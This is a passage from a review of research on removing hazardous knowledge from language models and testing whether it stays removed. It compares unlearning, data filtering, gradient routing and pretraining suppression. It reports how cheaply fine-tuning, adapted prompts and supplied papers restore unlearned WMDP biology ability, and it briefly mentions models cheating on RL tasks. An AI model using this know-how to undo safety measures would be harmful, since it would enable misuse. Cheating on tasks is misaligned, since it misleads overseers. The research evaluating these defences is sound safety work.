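Six of the eight methods left the model useful, but tampering reversed more than 30 points of each one's effect. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the biology score by more than 25 points.

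Prompting attacks were much less effective. The best one raised the circuit-breaking model's score by only two points, which suggests that unlearning can offer some protection for a closed model whose users cannot fine-tune it. But these were general-purpose attacks. When Łucki and colleagues adapted one to target unlearning, it raised the RMU model's score to 53.9%. They needed access to the weights to find the prompt, so the attack would be harder for an outsider.

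### Was the knowledge hidden or erased?

When a model's score recovers after fine-tuning, the knowledge may have been there all along, or the fine-tuning may have taught it again. Some of Che and colleagues' attacks used biology papers from the collection that Li and colleagues had gathered to match the WMDP questions, so the models could have learned a few answers from those papers. Even a fast recovery does not prove that the knowledge was still there. Marosi and Antal's chess models needed very little training to learn a skill they had never been taught, because they already knew the rest of the game.

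Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to separate the two explanations. They start with a strict standard. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights before unlearning and U(θ) the weights afterwards. Unlearning has erased the answer only if

I( U(θ); Y ) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, the weights after successful unlearning should look no different.

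Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger approximate it. They collect facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and make the model unlearn all of them. Then they retrain it on four-fifths of the facts (628 questions) and test it on the remaining 157. Since the retraining facts give no clue to the others, if the model can now answer those 157 questions, the answers must still have been in its weights.

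They tried gradient difference, RMU and training on random wrong answers, and calculated a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had left the model's other abilities mostly intact. This rate slightly overstates the recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 65% on four-option questions, where guessing alone scores 25%, a rate of 88% would mean a score of about 57%. The model would then have recovered about 80% of its original advantage over guessing.

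Stronger unlearning did not help much. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until it ruined the model, whose accuracy on the subjects it was supposed to keep fell to 25%. Retraining still brought back much of the knowledge of dates, so RMU had not erased those facts.

They also checked the test itself. In one control, they invented people with random birth years and retrained an ordinary model on some of them. The model had never seen the others, so it should have failed on them. Its best score was 31.2%, not far above guessing. In another control, they deliberately hid knowledge in a model. They taught it birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to suppress some of those years. Accuracy on the suppressed years dropped from 98% to 35%, but retraining the model on some of them quickly raised its accuracy on the rest to 83%.

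Recovery of an isolated fact is therefore strong evidence that the model still held it. Recovery is weaker evidence for WMDP, where a model may be able to work out an answer from other things it knows. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) studies this problem with family relationships. A model that has lost the fact that two people are siblings can still deduce it if it knows who their parents are. The study tested four unlearning methods on four models and 55 target facts. No method removed 80% of the facts it had to remove to block such deductions while keeping the model at least 80% accurate on the remaining facts.

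Another possible explanation is that the models recovered test-taking skill rather than knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions. Some of the weaker recoveries, such as the 45% to 47% that Łucki and colleagues got from the NPO model with several of their techniques, could therefore reflect little knowledge of biology. Choosing the longest answer cannot explain the RMU model's 61.6%, or the results on dates, where all the answers have the same length.

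The distinction between stored and deduced answers matters less to someone deciding whether to release a model than to a researcher, because an attacker can recover the answers with little effort either way.

A failed recovery is harder to interpret than a successful one. Deeb and Roger point out that a method could hide each fact in a different part of the network, so retraining on some facts might not recover the rest. Their test also does not cover skills such as programming, which nobody can divide into pieces that give no information about one another.

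One of Deeb and Roger's results does look like real forgetting. When they fine-tuned a model on invented birth years and then removed them with gradient difference or wrong answers, the recovery rate was under 35%. They suspect that fine-tuning makes only superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. Researchers who test unlearning on made-up facts they have just taught a model may therefore overestimate how well it would work on knowledge from pretraining.

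### Training against simulated tampering

Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make unlearning last by attacking the model during training. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), begins with a model that has already had some ordinary unlearning. In each round, a simulated attacker fine-tunes the model on dangerous text for 64 steps. The developer then adjusts the model's weights from before the attack so that the same attack would achieve less. In symbols, TAR minimises

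λ₁ · E[ L_TR( attack(θ) ) ] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ).

Here attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, L_TR is low when the attack has failed, and E averages over different attacks. L_retain protects the model's other abilities, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each goal.

The choice of L_TR mattered. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded a high loss after the attack, the model's loss rose sharply during the attacker's first few steps and then quickly fell again. Rewarding uncertainty, meaning predictions spread evenly over the possible next tokens, worked better and eventually blocked the attack at every step.

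This takes far more computing than RMU. Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 rounds, and even one full attack per round would have required 48,000 fine-tuning steps in total, although they used a shortcut to reduce this work. They also approximated how each weight influences the outcome of an attack, because calculating it exactly would have taken a great deal of computing.

They then subjected the model to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. Its average score on WMDP biology afterwards was 35.2%, compared with 64.9% for an RMU model. A few attacks still succeeded, mainly those that trained a small number of added weights or used learning rates unlike those in the simulations. TAR also reduced the model's accuracy in other academic subjects by an average of 10.6 points.

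The real damage was probably worse than that, because a model can pick the right letter on a multiple-choice exam without being able to write a sentence. Che and colleagues confirmed that TAR resists tampering, since only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised its biology score by more than 10 points. But when they had the model hold conversations, it struggled to write fluently, scoring 1.2 out of 10, so its tamper resistance is not much of an achievement because nobody would want to use it.

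### Copying the behaviour into a fresh network

An experiment by Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, helps explain why fine-tuning so often fails to erase a capability. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. Then they fine-tuned the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. Judging by its outputs, the bilingual model appeared to have forgotten Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean text, the bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it.

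An untrained network that learned to copy the same predictions, however, picked up Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The same pattern appeared in arithmetic, where multiplication and division were the skills to be forgotten. Both copies had learned from the same predictions, so the difference came from their starting weights.

Developers already use distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's outputs, to make smaller, cheaper models. Lee and colleagues propose unlearning first and distilling afterwards, so that the new network learns the unlearned model's behavior without the abilities that remain in the old weights. In their language and arithmetic experiments, this made relearning much slower with all three unlearning methods they tried, in some cases nearly as slow as after perfect filtering. It worked less well when the unlearned model was a poor one to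 copy, as with RMU in arithmetic.

Distilling into an untrained network costs a lot, so Lee and colleagues also tried a compromise called UNDO. Instead of starting from nothing, they damage the unlearned model and then repair it by distillation. The starting weights are

θ_start = (1 − m) · θ + m · b · N,

where θ holds the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, b sets the scale of the noise, and m sets how much of the old model to destroy. A larger m makes relearning slower but the repair longer. At the strongest settings, UNDO was about as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data, and used 60% to 80% of the computing. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, which would spare a developer most of the labelling work that makes filtering difficult.

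These figures come from very small models; the language experiments used one with 100 million parameters. On WMDP, with Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, UNDO again slowed relearning, but it lowered MMLU scores by an average of 4.88% and did not clearly beat rival methods. Lee and colleagues think the repair was too brief, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training. That is plausible, but this experiment doesn't show that a full repair of a large model would work. For a developer that plans to distil its model anyway, unlearning beforehand adds little cost and seems worth trying.

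### Newer methods

Other researchers have kept refining RMU. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that RMU disturbs all of a layer's features alike, and proposes a more selective version. The method in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) was tested on two models, with 8 billion and 34 billion parameters. It produced lower scores than RMU on WMDP biology and cybersecurity, and slightly higher scores on MMLU.

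Such scores are a poor guide to durability. In Che and colleagues' comparison, a method called Erasure of Language Memory had the lowest biology score after unlearning (24%) but the highest after tampering (71%). A new method also needs to pass the recovery tests before a developer can rely on it for an open-weight model.

RMU also adds little when applied after filtering. In Glarou and Jaggi's medical experiments, models given both treatments needed 1.3 to 1.5 times as much fine-tuning as models given filtering alone to match the unfiltered model's loss on medical articles. This advantage hardly grew with model size. For the largest model, with about a billion parameters, it was about 50,000 extra tokens, or half a novel. Adding RMU also made the models noticeably worse at biology.

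## Can training be arranged so that an ability is easy to remove or hard to relearn?

Developers can do this to some extent if they plan for it before pretraining. Ordinary training spreads what a model learns about a subject across weights that it also uses for other subjects, which makes the subject hard to remove later. Gradient routing steers that learning into a chosen part of the network, which the developer can then delete. In small models, it has worked about as well as filtering the training data when the labels are good, and much better when many labels are missing. Another approach, suppression during pretraining, repeatedly pushes the model away from the subject while it learns everything else. In one experiment, a model trained this way needed 20 times as much text to relearn medicine as a model trained on filtered data, though the amount was still tiny.

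### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, any text can change any weight. For each text, the training algorithm computes a gradient, which tells it how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, add a mask that depends on the text. In its simplest form, text x changes a weight w by

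Δw = −η · m(w, x) · ∂L(x)/∂w,

where η is the size of the step, ∂L/∂w is the gradient for that weight and m is the mask. If m is 1, the weight learns from the text as usual. If m is 0, the text leaves the weight alone. The whole network still helps to predict the text, and the mask only controls which parts learn from it.

To remove a subject this way, a developer first labels the text about it, then adds spare units to the network and trains the model from scratch. Labelled text updates the spare units, while a mask blocks or weakens its effect on the original units in the same layers. After training, the developer deletes the spare units and briefly fine-tunes the model on harmless text to repair the damage.

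Cloud and colleagues tested gradient routing on a model with 28 million parameters that they trained on children's stories. They wanted it to be bad at stories that mention forests, trees or woodland, which made up a fifth of the total. When they labelled every such story, filtering worked better than gradient routing, which was no more durable than RMU, the standard unlearning method, once they allowed for the general damage gradient routing had done. When they left some of the stories unlabelled, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, even after they retrained each model on 64 forest stories. But it also made the model worse at other stories, and this damage grew as they routed more text.

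### Absorption

Gradient routing can cope with missing labels, even though an unlabelled forest story can update any weight in the network, just as a story that slips past a filter can. Cloud and colleagues propose an explanation they call absorption. Labelled stories build features in the spare units that help predict text about forests. Those features also become active on unlabelled forest stories and help predict them. The model then makes smaller errors on those stories, so the rest of the network has less to learn from them.

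In another of their experiments, this spread from one word to related words. They trained a model with 303 million parameters and routed the updates for "California" to one channel of the network's internal activity. After training, the words most closely tied to that channel included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, whose updates they had not routed.

Results from DEMix, an older design, also fit the explanation. DEMix has one module for ordinary text and another for the subject to be removed, and only one runs at a time. The removable module therefore cannot help predict unlabelled text, and nothing stops the other module from learning the subject. In the forest experiment, DEMix removed nothing unless every forest story had a label.

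Cloud and colleagues also tried a more realistic subject with a model of 700 million parameters. They routed 20 words and word fragments, including "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", into a small group of units. Deleting those units badly damaged the whole model, raising its loss by 1.69 on the biology papers that accompany the WMDP benchmark and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. They repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text, then retrained it on two of the biology papers. Its loss was still 0.18 higher than before on biology, but only 0.03 higher on web text. The biology figure barely changed when they left out the 20 routed words, so the model had lost more than those words. Still, 0.18 is a small effect to remain after retraining on two papers.

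Cloud and colleagues say that results depend heavily on which text a developer routes, where it goes and how strong the masks are.

### A stricter mask

*Beyond Data Filtering* introduces a version of gradient routing called Selective Gradient Masking. The original version blocks the learning signal partway through the network. This also distorts the updates to other layers and lets some of the dangerous text change weights that the developer will keep. The new version calculates every update from dangerous text normally, then discards the ones that would change those weights. When a text is clearly harmless, it switches off the removable part so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. Text with an uncertain label trains the whole network.

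The researchers first trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. The removable part was small, with about 3% of the units in each layer. They hid the labels of some of the Spanish text and measured how much Spanish got into the rest of the network:

leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens in the training data.

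In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the removable part, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore 965,000 ÷ 144,000,000, or about 0.7%. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because a model learns from text the filter missed as it would from any other text. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In the largest model, it stayed at 2% or less with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled.

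The researchers also looked for absorption directly by giving a trained model unlabelled text and measuring which weights the text would change most. Spanish text mainly changed the removable part, as the theory predicts. But its updates to the rest of the network were nearly as large as those from English text, so their size can't fully explain why so little Spanish leaked.

They then removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They identified the biology articles by Wikipedia's own topic labels, which are imperfect because an article about a disease may contain plenty of biology but carry the label "medicine". They compared their method with a weak filter, which dropped only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

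They express the results as a compute penalty. A 95% penalty on biology means that an unfiltered model could match the treated model in biology with 95% less compute. A negative penalty means that the treated model did better than the unfiltered one.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
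| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The new method removed the most biology knowledge and did much less damage to neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. The filtered models gained general knowledge because the freed computing went to training them on more articles about culture, geography and history.

A developer might still prefer the weak filter because it removed nearly as much biology, and its penalty on neighbouring subjects was 7% instead of 38%. The researchers share Rathi and Radford's worry that a leading model could learn biology from the documents a filter misses, but experiments on models this small cannot show whether that would happen.

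Gradient masking was about as durable as filtering. The researchers fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology text as well as the unfiltered model. This took 92 million biology tokens after either gradient masking or strict filtering, 85 million after weak filtering, and 13 million after RMU.

### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues extended gradient routing to several subjects at once and to larger models. They score their models with a compute ratio, which compares a treated model with an unfiltered one:

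compute ratio = training the unfiltered model needs to match the treated model's loss ÷ all the training the unfiltered model had.

Suppose the unfiltered model trained for 10,000 steps. If a treated model predicts virology papers as well as the unfiltered model did at step 6,000, its compute ratio for virology is 0.6. Ideally the ratio would be at least 1 for everything the developer wants to keep and 0 for everything else. The ratio is roughly the inverse of Rathi and Radford's slowdown, so a slowdown of 30 corresponds to a ratio of about 0.03.

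A model that has never read a virology paper can still predict much of one from its knowledge of English and general science, so a ratio of 0.6 does not mean that the model knows 60% of virology. This general knowledge helps explain why the ratio stays well above 0 in these experiments even with a perfect filter. The unfiltered model also read relatively little about each special subject, so filtering had less of an advantage to remove.

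### One model with removable modules

Roland and colleagues call their method GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. A standard language model has a large block of units in each layer. GRAM keeps this block as a core and adds a small module for each special subject. The layer adds up whatever the active parts produce:

output = E₁(h) + m₂ · E₂(h) + … + m_N · E_N(h).

Here h is the input to the layer, E₁ is the core, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is set to 1 to include a module and 0 to leave it out.

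When the model trains on a virology paper, the core and the virology module both run. The module always learns from the paper, but in the main experiments the core learns from it only half the time, so some virology reaches the core by design. When Roland and colleagues raised this share from none to all in tests on children's stories, the compute ratio rose from 0.90 to 0.97 on general stories, but it also rose from 0.69 to 0.89 on the topics they wanted to remove. On ordinary text, the core sometimes runs alongside a randomly chosen module, so that it works well whether the modules are on or off.

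The researchers compared GRAM with model branching, a simpler way to get several versions of a model. The developer trains a base model on filtered data, then fine-tunes a separate branch on each special subject. A branch can be a complete copy of the model or a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, that attaches to the shared base. The researchers also tested MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted subject.

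The table gives compute ratios for a model with 26 million parameters trained on children's stories. Four of the 48 story topics were removable.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (five separate models) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Branching, full copies | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
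| Branching, LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM came very close to filtering in every column. Fine-tuning almost completely reversed the unlearning.

The main experiment trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four special subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Lisp stood in for specialised code, such as a company's private software. GRAM again roughly matched filtering in both what it kept and what it removed. With the virology module switched on, the model's compute ratio for virology was about 0.98. To reach that ratio, Roland and colleagues had to sample the special texts three or four times as often as usual, but they have since found a change to the training procedure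 that they think makes this unnecessary.

The researchers wanted five versions of the model, one with no special subjects and four with one each. Filtering needs a full training run for each version, while GRAM produced all five with the computing of a single run. That is a fifth of what filtering needs, but no less than branching used. GRAM's four modules can be switched on or off in 16 combinations, and its performance on virology held steady when all four were on. LoRA adapters, by contrast, interfered with one another when more than one was active.

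Roland and colleagues then trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, both filtering and GRAM left them further behind the unfiltered model on the removed subjects, with little loss elsewhere. They suspect that small models mostly learn general language skills, while larger ones learn more about specific subjects and so lose more when they never train on them.

The larger models also resisted fine-tuning better, but this result is less impressive because every model was fine-tuned on the same sample of about half a million tokens, which is a much smaller share of a large model's training data than of a small one's. Each method also had only one training run at 2 billion parameters and one at 5 billion.

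GRAM's clearest advantage appeared when Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels in a test on 400-million-parameter models. Filtering and branching had to treat unlabelled text as ordinary text, so their models learned the special subjects from it. Their compute ratio on those subjects was 0.85, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. Absorption is the likely reason for the difference, though they have not tested this directly. GRAM's ratio on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99 for filtering.

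This suggests that a developer with reliable labels has little reason to choose GRAM over branching unless it wants to combine subjects freely. Roland and colleagues warn, however, that their tests favoured LoRA adapters because each special subject had little text. Adapters may be too small to hold what a model could learn from much more text.

They list several other limitations. It may be impossible to separate a dangerous subject cleanly from a useful one that overlaps with it. Nobody has tried GRAM on a leading model, and building it into a production system would take a lot of work that developers might prefer to avoid. The experiments measured how well models predict text, not whether they can carry out tasks. None of the models went through post-training, which might undo the separation. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues,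 2026) applies gradient routing to post-training, but to stop models from cheating on tasks rather than to remove dangerous knowledge.

### A general version and a specialist version

If an ability sits in a removable part, a developer can offer the same model with or without it. The public could use a version without the virology module, while a vaccine laboratory vetted by the developer could use one with it switched on. With GRAM, both groups could share a single deployed model, which matters when only a few customers need the specialist version. The developer could also delete the modules and release the weights publicly.

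A module can also be partly switched on. Roland and colleagues replaced the on-off switch with a number between 0 and 1. As they raised the number, performance on the module's subject rose smoothly and general performance stayed the same.

Isolating an ability is only worthwhile if the specialist version is good at its subject, and strong isolation can make it worse. In the Wikipedia experiment, the standard settings for Selective Gradient Masking left even the complete model poor at biology, with a compute penalty of 85% before anything was deleted, because a small removable part had to learn the whole subject almost by itself. *Beyond Data Filtering* also reports a looser setting, with a larger removable part that shared more with the rest of the model. This cut the complete model's penalty to 30%. After deletion, the penalty on biology was 88%, compared with 95% for the weak filter, so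 improving the specialist model left slightly more biology ability in the general one.

This arrangement protects better against misuse by ordinary users than against theft, because someone who stole the complete set of weights would also get the modules.

### Suppression during pretraining

Gradient routing makes a subject easier to remove, but the resulting model is about as easy to retrain on that subject as a model trained on filtered data. Glarou and Jaggi tried to make the subject harder to relearn. Their method, DETER, first filters medical documents out of the training data. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, it applies one step of gradient ascent on the most clearly medical of the removed documents.

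The ordinary training in between gives the model a chance to recover from the damage that gradient ascent tends to do to its other abilities. The extra steps increase computation by about 2%, and the method needs a third to a half more memory.

Training algorithms keep running averages of past updates and use them to decide how to change each weight. DETER uses the additional memory to keep separate averages for ordinary training and gradient ascent, which turned out to be important. When Glarou and Jaggi used a single set for both in a small model, the model's loss on biology abstracts rose by 25.6, compared with 0.57 with separate sets. The single set also seemed to suppress medicine far more strongly, but nearly all of the extra suppression disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

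The table shows how many millions of tokens of medical articles each model had to be trained on to predict such articles as well as the unfiltered model.

| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Token removal | Filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
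| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

DETER's lead over document filtering grew from 3 times as many tokens in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. The harm to other subjects was modest. In the largest model, the loss on general web text was 0.01 higher than in the unfiltered model. The loss on correct answers rose by 0.59 for biology exam questions, compared with 0.44 with filtering alone, and by 4.09 for medical questions, compared with 1.27.

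In absolute terms, relearning still took very little training. The largest model had trained on about 20 billion tokens. Relearning took 2.09 million, or about 0.01% of that, compared with 0.0005% after filtering alone. The text an attacker needed grew from roughly one novel's worth to about twenty. Glarou and Jaggi used about 41,000 tokens in each fine-tuning step, so the attack took around 50 steps. At the price estimated earlier for the attacks on the *Deep Ignorance* models, $50 for about 300 million tokens, the attack would cost about 35 cents.

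These token counts are not comparable with the 92 million in the Wikipedia experiment, where even the weakly filtered model needed 85 million tokens. The largest filtered model here needed only 100,000. The two teams used different models, texts and fine-tuning settings, so only comparisons within each study mean much.

When the DETER model with 521 million parameters had caught up with the unfiltered model on medical articles, it was still worse at medical questions. It was also worse at them than the filtered model was when it caught up. Glarou and Jaggi then continued the attack on their two largest models to 0.08% of the pretraining tokens. The DETER models remained worse at medical questions than the filtered ones throughout, but by the end they were no worse than models trained with token removal. DETER's ninefold lead over token removal in the table may therefore overstate its practical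 advantage. The two methods might work better together, but Glarou and Jaggi did not test the combination.

It is also unclear why DETER works. The model may know less medicine to begin with, or gradient ascent may have left its weights in a state that makes medicine harder to learn. The trend with model size is promising, but it rests on one pretraining run at each size, and medicine is only a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Glarou and Jaggi did not try every kind of attack, and every model they attacked eventually caught up with the unfiltered one on medical articles.

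## What can a model still do once the knowledge is gone?

A model that has lost its knowledge of a subject can still use information about it that someone supplies. Models trained on filtered data answered questions about dangerous biology almost as well as unfiltered ones when researchers put the relevant text in the prompt. A model might also work out a missing fact by reasoning, or piece it together from hints in the rest of its training data. The evidence for these two abilities is weaker and comes from harmless subjects.

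### Giving the model the missing text

O'Brien and colleagues tested their models with multiple-choice questions, which a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote from the abstracts of 1,000 scientific papers on the dangerous subject. An expert should be able to answer each question without help, while a non-expert should find it hard at first but trivial after reading the abstract. The closed-book version of the test included only the questions, and the open-book version also included the abstracts.

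The filtered models did little better than guessing on the closed-book exam. O'Brien and colleagues report that these models nearly matched the unfiltered model when given the abstracts. The unfiltered model may have kept a small lead because it could combine the abstracts with knowledge from its training.

Circuit breaking, the post-training method that disrupts a model's internal activity on a dangerous subject, helped on the open-book exam, where filtering did not. Filtered models that also had circuit breaking did badly even when given the answer. The combination also held up better than filtering alone when O'Brien and colleagues put 16 worked questions and answers in the prompt or manipulated the model's internal activity directly. But fine-tuning easily removes circuit breaking. When the researchers fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstracts, every defence they had tried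 failed, including the combinations.

This exam shows that a filtered model can still read about the subject, but not that it would be much use to an attacker, because the questions were meant to be easy for any non-expert who had the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues similarly note in a footnote that a model that needs a search tool to find dangerous information probably offers limited uplift, since a person could use the same tool without the model.

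The paper's lead author, O'Brien, has since worried in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that the work painted "a too rosy picture of data filtering" and should have stressed that filtering is not enough for open-weight models. The footnote's argument also gets weaker as models improve. A capable model could explain a paper that a novice can't follow, or apply it to a new problem, neither of which the open-book exam tested.

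### Looking things up

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, had predicted the open-book result. They argue that a user can put removed knowledge back through the prompt, so that

M̂(prompt + X) ≈ M(X).

Shumailov and colleagues argue that, with the right prompt, a model that has unlearned a subject can still answer questions on it much as the original model did. This would be true even if the unlearning were perfect, because a model that never saw the material in training can still read it in the prompt. They ran no experiments, but the open-book exam supports their argument.

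Looking things up is harder in practice than in the exam, which O'Brien and colleagues compare to a search that always returns the right passage and nothing misleading or contradictory. A model with a real search tool has to decide what to look for and which sources to trust, and one that knows nothing about the subject may do both badly. The researchers did not test their models with live search, so their study doesn't show how much the lack of background knowledge would matter. Some dangerous information may also be hard to find.

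One reply is that the company hosting a model can see the papers a user pastes in, the searches the model runs and the pages that come back, and can run a safety classifier over all of them. An unfiltered model might answer from memory after one vaguely worded question, while a filtered model needs the dangerous text to pass through the company's system first, which gives the classifier more to catch. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could even use this reliance on outside text to control access, by letting only trusted users' models consult databases of dual-use knowledge.

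This reply has some force for hosted models, but it makes removal depend on monitoring. A classifier that can catch dangerous text entering the model can probably also catch dangerous answers, in which case removal adds less. Shumailov and colleagues also doubt that any such filter can be complete, because whether a request is harmful often depends on its context.

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it privately and keep a folder of papers on the same computer for the model to read. The developer never sees the prompts. A journal's website might record the paper downloads, but they would look much like a biology student's.

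### Working it out from what remains

Shumailov and colleagues illustrate this possibility with animals. Suppose a model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. If a developer removes the concept of a tiger, the model still knows about cats, size and stripes, so a user can restore the concept just by describing a tiger as a big, striped cat. Also removing the concept of stripes would make this harder, but would damage what the model knows about zebras. In the same way, a model that can help with school chemistry keeps some of the knowledge that goes into making a bomb.

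Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, measured this trade-off in two open-weight models with 27 billion and 31 billion parameters. They used facts about characters in the Harry Potter books. For each model they chose 100 facts to remove, then looked for chains of other facts that imply them, such as a shared father for two siblings. A chain is only as strong as its weakest link, so they define the model's confidence in a chain P as

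C(P) = min u(t), over the facts t in P,

where u(t) is the model's confidence in one fact. A chain scores 1 if the model now gets any link wrong, and otherwise 1 − C_after(P) ÷ C_before(P). An average score of 0 means that unlearning left the chains as strong as before, and 1 means that it broke all of them.

They compared three approaches: removing only the target facts, also removing every supporting fact they had found, and removing just enough supporting facts to cut each chain. The table shows the results with gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method.

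| Model | Facts removed | Chains broken (0 to 1) | Answers on nearby facts unchanged | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31 billion) | None | 0 | 100% | 81.4% |
| | Targets only | 0.55 | 88.8% | 74.0% |
| | Targets and all supporting facts | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| | Targets and selected supporting facts | 0.69 | 90.5% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3.5 (27 billion) | None | 0 | 100% | 90.0% |
| | Targets only | 0.80 | 88.5% | 89.4% |
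| | Targets and all supporting facts | 0.96 | 70.7% | 87.4% |
| | Targets and selected supporting facts | 0.93 | 74.5% | 88.6% |

Removing all the supporting facts broke every chain in Gemma, but this means little because it also ruined the model, and a ruined model gets every fact wrong. Gradient ascent caused some of the damage. A gentler method broke 81% of the chains, and Gemma still scored 70.6% on the reasoning test. Selecting which facts to remove avoided the worst damage but left many of Gemma's chains intact. One likely reason is that the search found only half as many valid chains in Gemma as Wang and colleagues found in a map of relationships built from the books.

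Unlearning also gets harder as the list of facts grows. When Wang and colleagues raised the number of facts targeted in Qwen from 50 to 200, the average score across five unlearning methods fell from 0.99 to 0.73. A dangerous branch of biology contains far more than 200 facts, and nobody has fully mapped which ones imply others.

These scores show whether the supporting facts survive, but not whether the model can put them together. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, come closer to testing that. After making a model unlearn a person's country of citizenship, for instance, they ask which continent the person was a citizen in, without naming the country. They tried six unlearning methods on three models, with direct questions and six kinds of indirect ones, and measured how much of the original accuracy each method removed:

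forget quality = 1 − accuracy after unlearning ÷ accuracy before.

One method removed 80% of a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on direct questions, but none of its accuracy on indirect questions that require reasoning backwards from a false consequence. Sometimes accuracy on indirect questions fell more, as when RMU removed only 22% of an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on direct questions but more than 80% on three kinds of indirect question. Accuracy on direct questions is therefore a poor guide to what a model can still work out. A correct answer to an indirect question doesn't prove that the model deduced the targeted fact, because unlearning often leaves that fact in the weights.

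A model that was never trained on a subject gives a cleaner test. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931, when there were no modern programming languages. They tested a series of such models on short Python problems, with a few example programs in the prompt and 100 attempts at each problem. The only correct programs were single lines or small changes to an example. In one case, the model wrote a decoder for a simple cipher by changing a plus sign to a minus in the encoding program. Scores rose slowly with scale but stayed far below those of similar models trained on the modern web.

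That is reassuring about small models, but it is weak evidence about leading ones, which reason much better. Talkie also faced a harder task than a filtered model would, because it lacked nearly everything related to computing, whereas a model filtered for dangerous biology still knows the rest of biology. People invented every existing weapon without help from AI, so a model that reasons well enough could in principle rediscover the same knowledge, though people also relied on laboratory experiments. No one has yet demonstrated this for dangerous subjects.

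### Picking it up from related subjects

A model might also recover missing facts during training. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tests whether a model can infer something that no single training document states. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the distances between "City 50337" and known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away. The model could then identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about its country and food. In other tasks, models worked out how biased a coin was from individual flips, and described a mathematical function from examples of its inputs and outputs.

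GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both, so this ability may grow as models improve. The ability was also unreliable, particularly in smaller models and with complicated patterns. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 examples for each hidden city, all pointing to the same answer, and did not test whether fewer would be enough. GPT-3.5 had also already learned a great deal about Paris, so it only had to attach a new name to a familiar place. A model whose training data had been filtered to remove dangerous biology would have to piece together facts missing from that data. *Connecting the Dots* suggests that descriptions of standard laboratory methods might contain enough hints, but does not test this.

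There is better evidence that skills carry over from related subjects. Marosi and Antal's chess models, trained only on games without checks, were nearly as good at responding to a check as models trained on every kind of game. The same may be true of hacking, which draws on general programming ability and can improve without targeted training.

### What the tests measure

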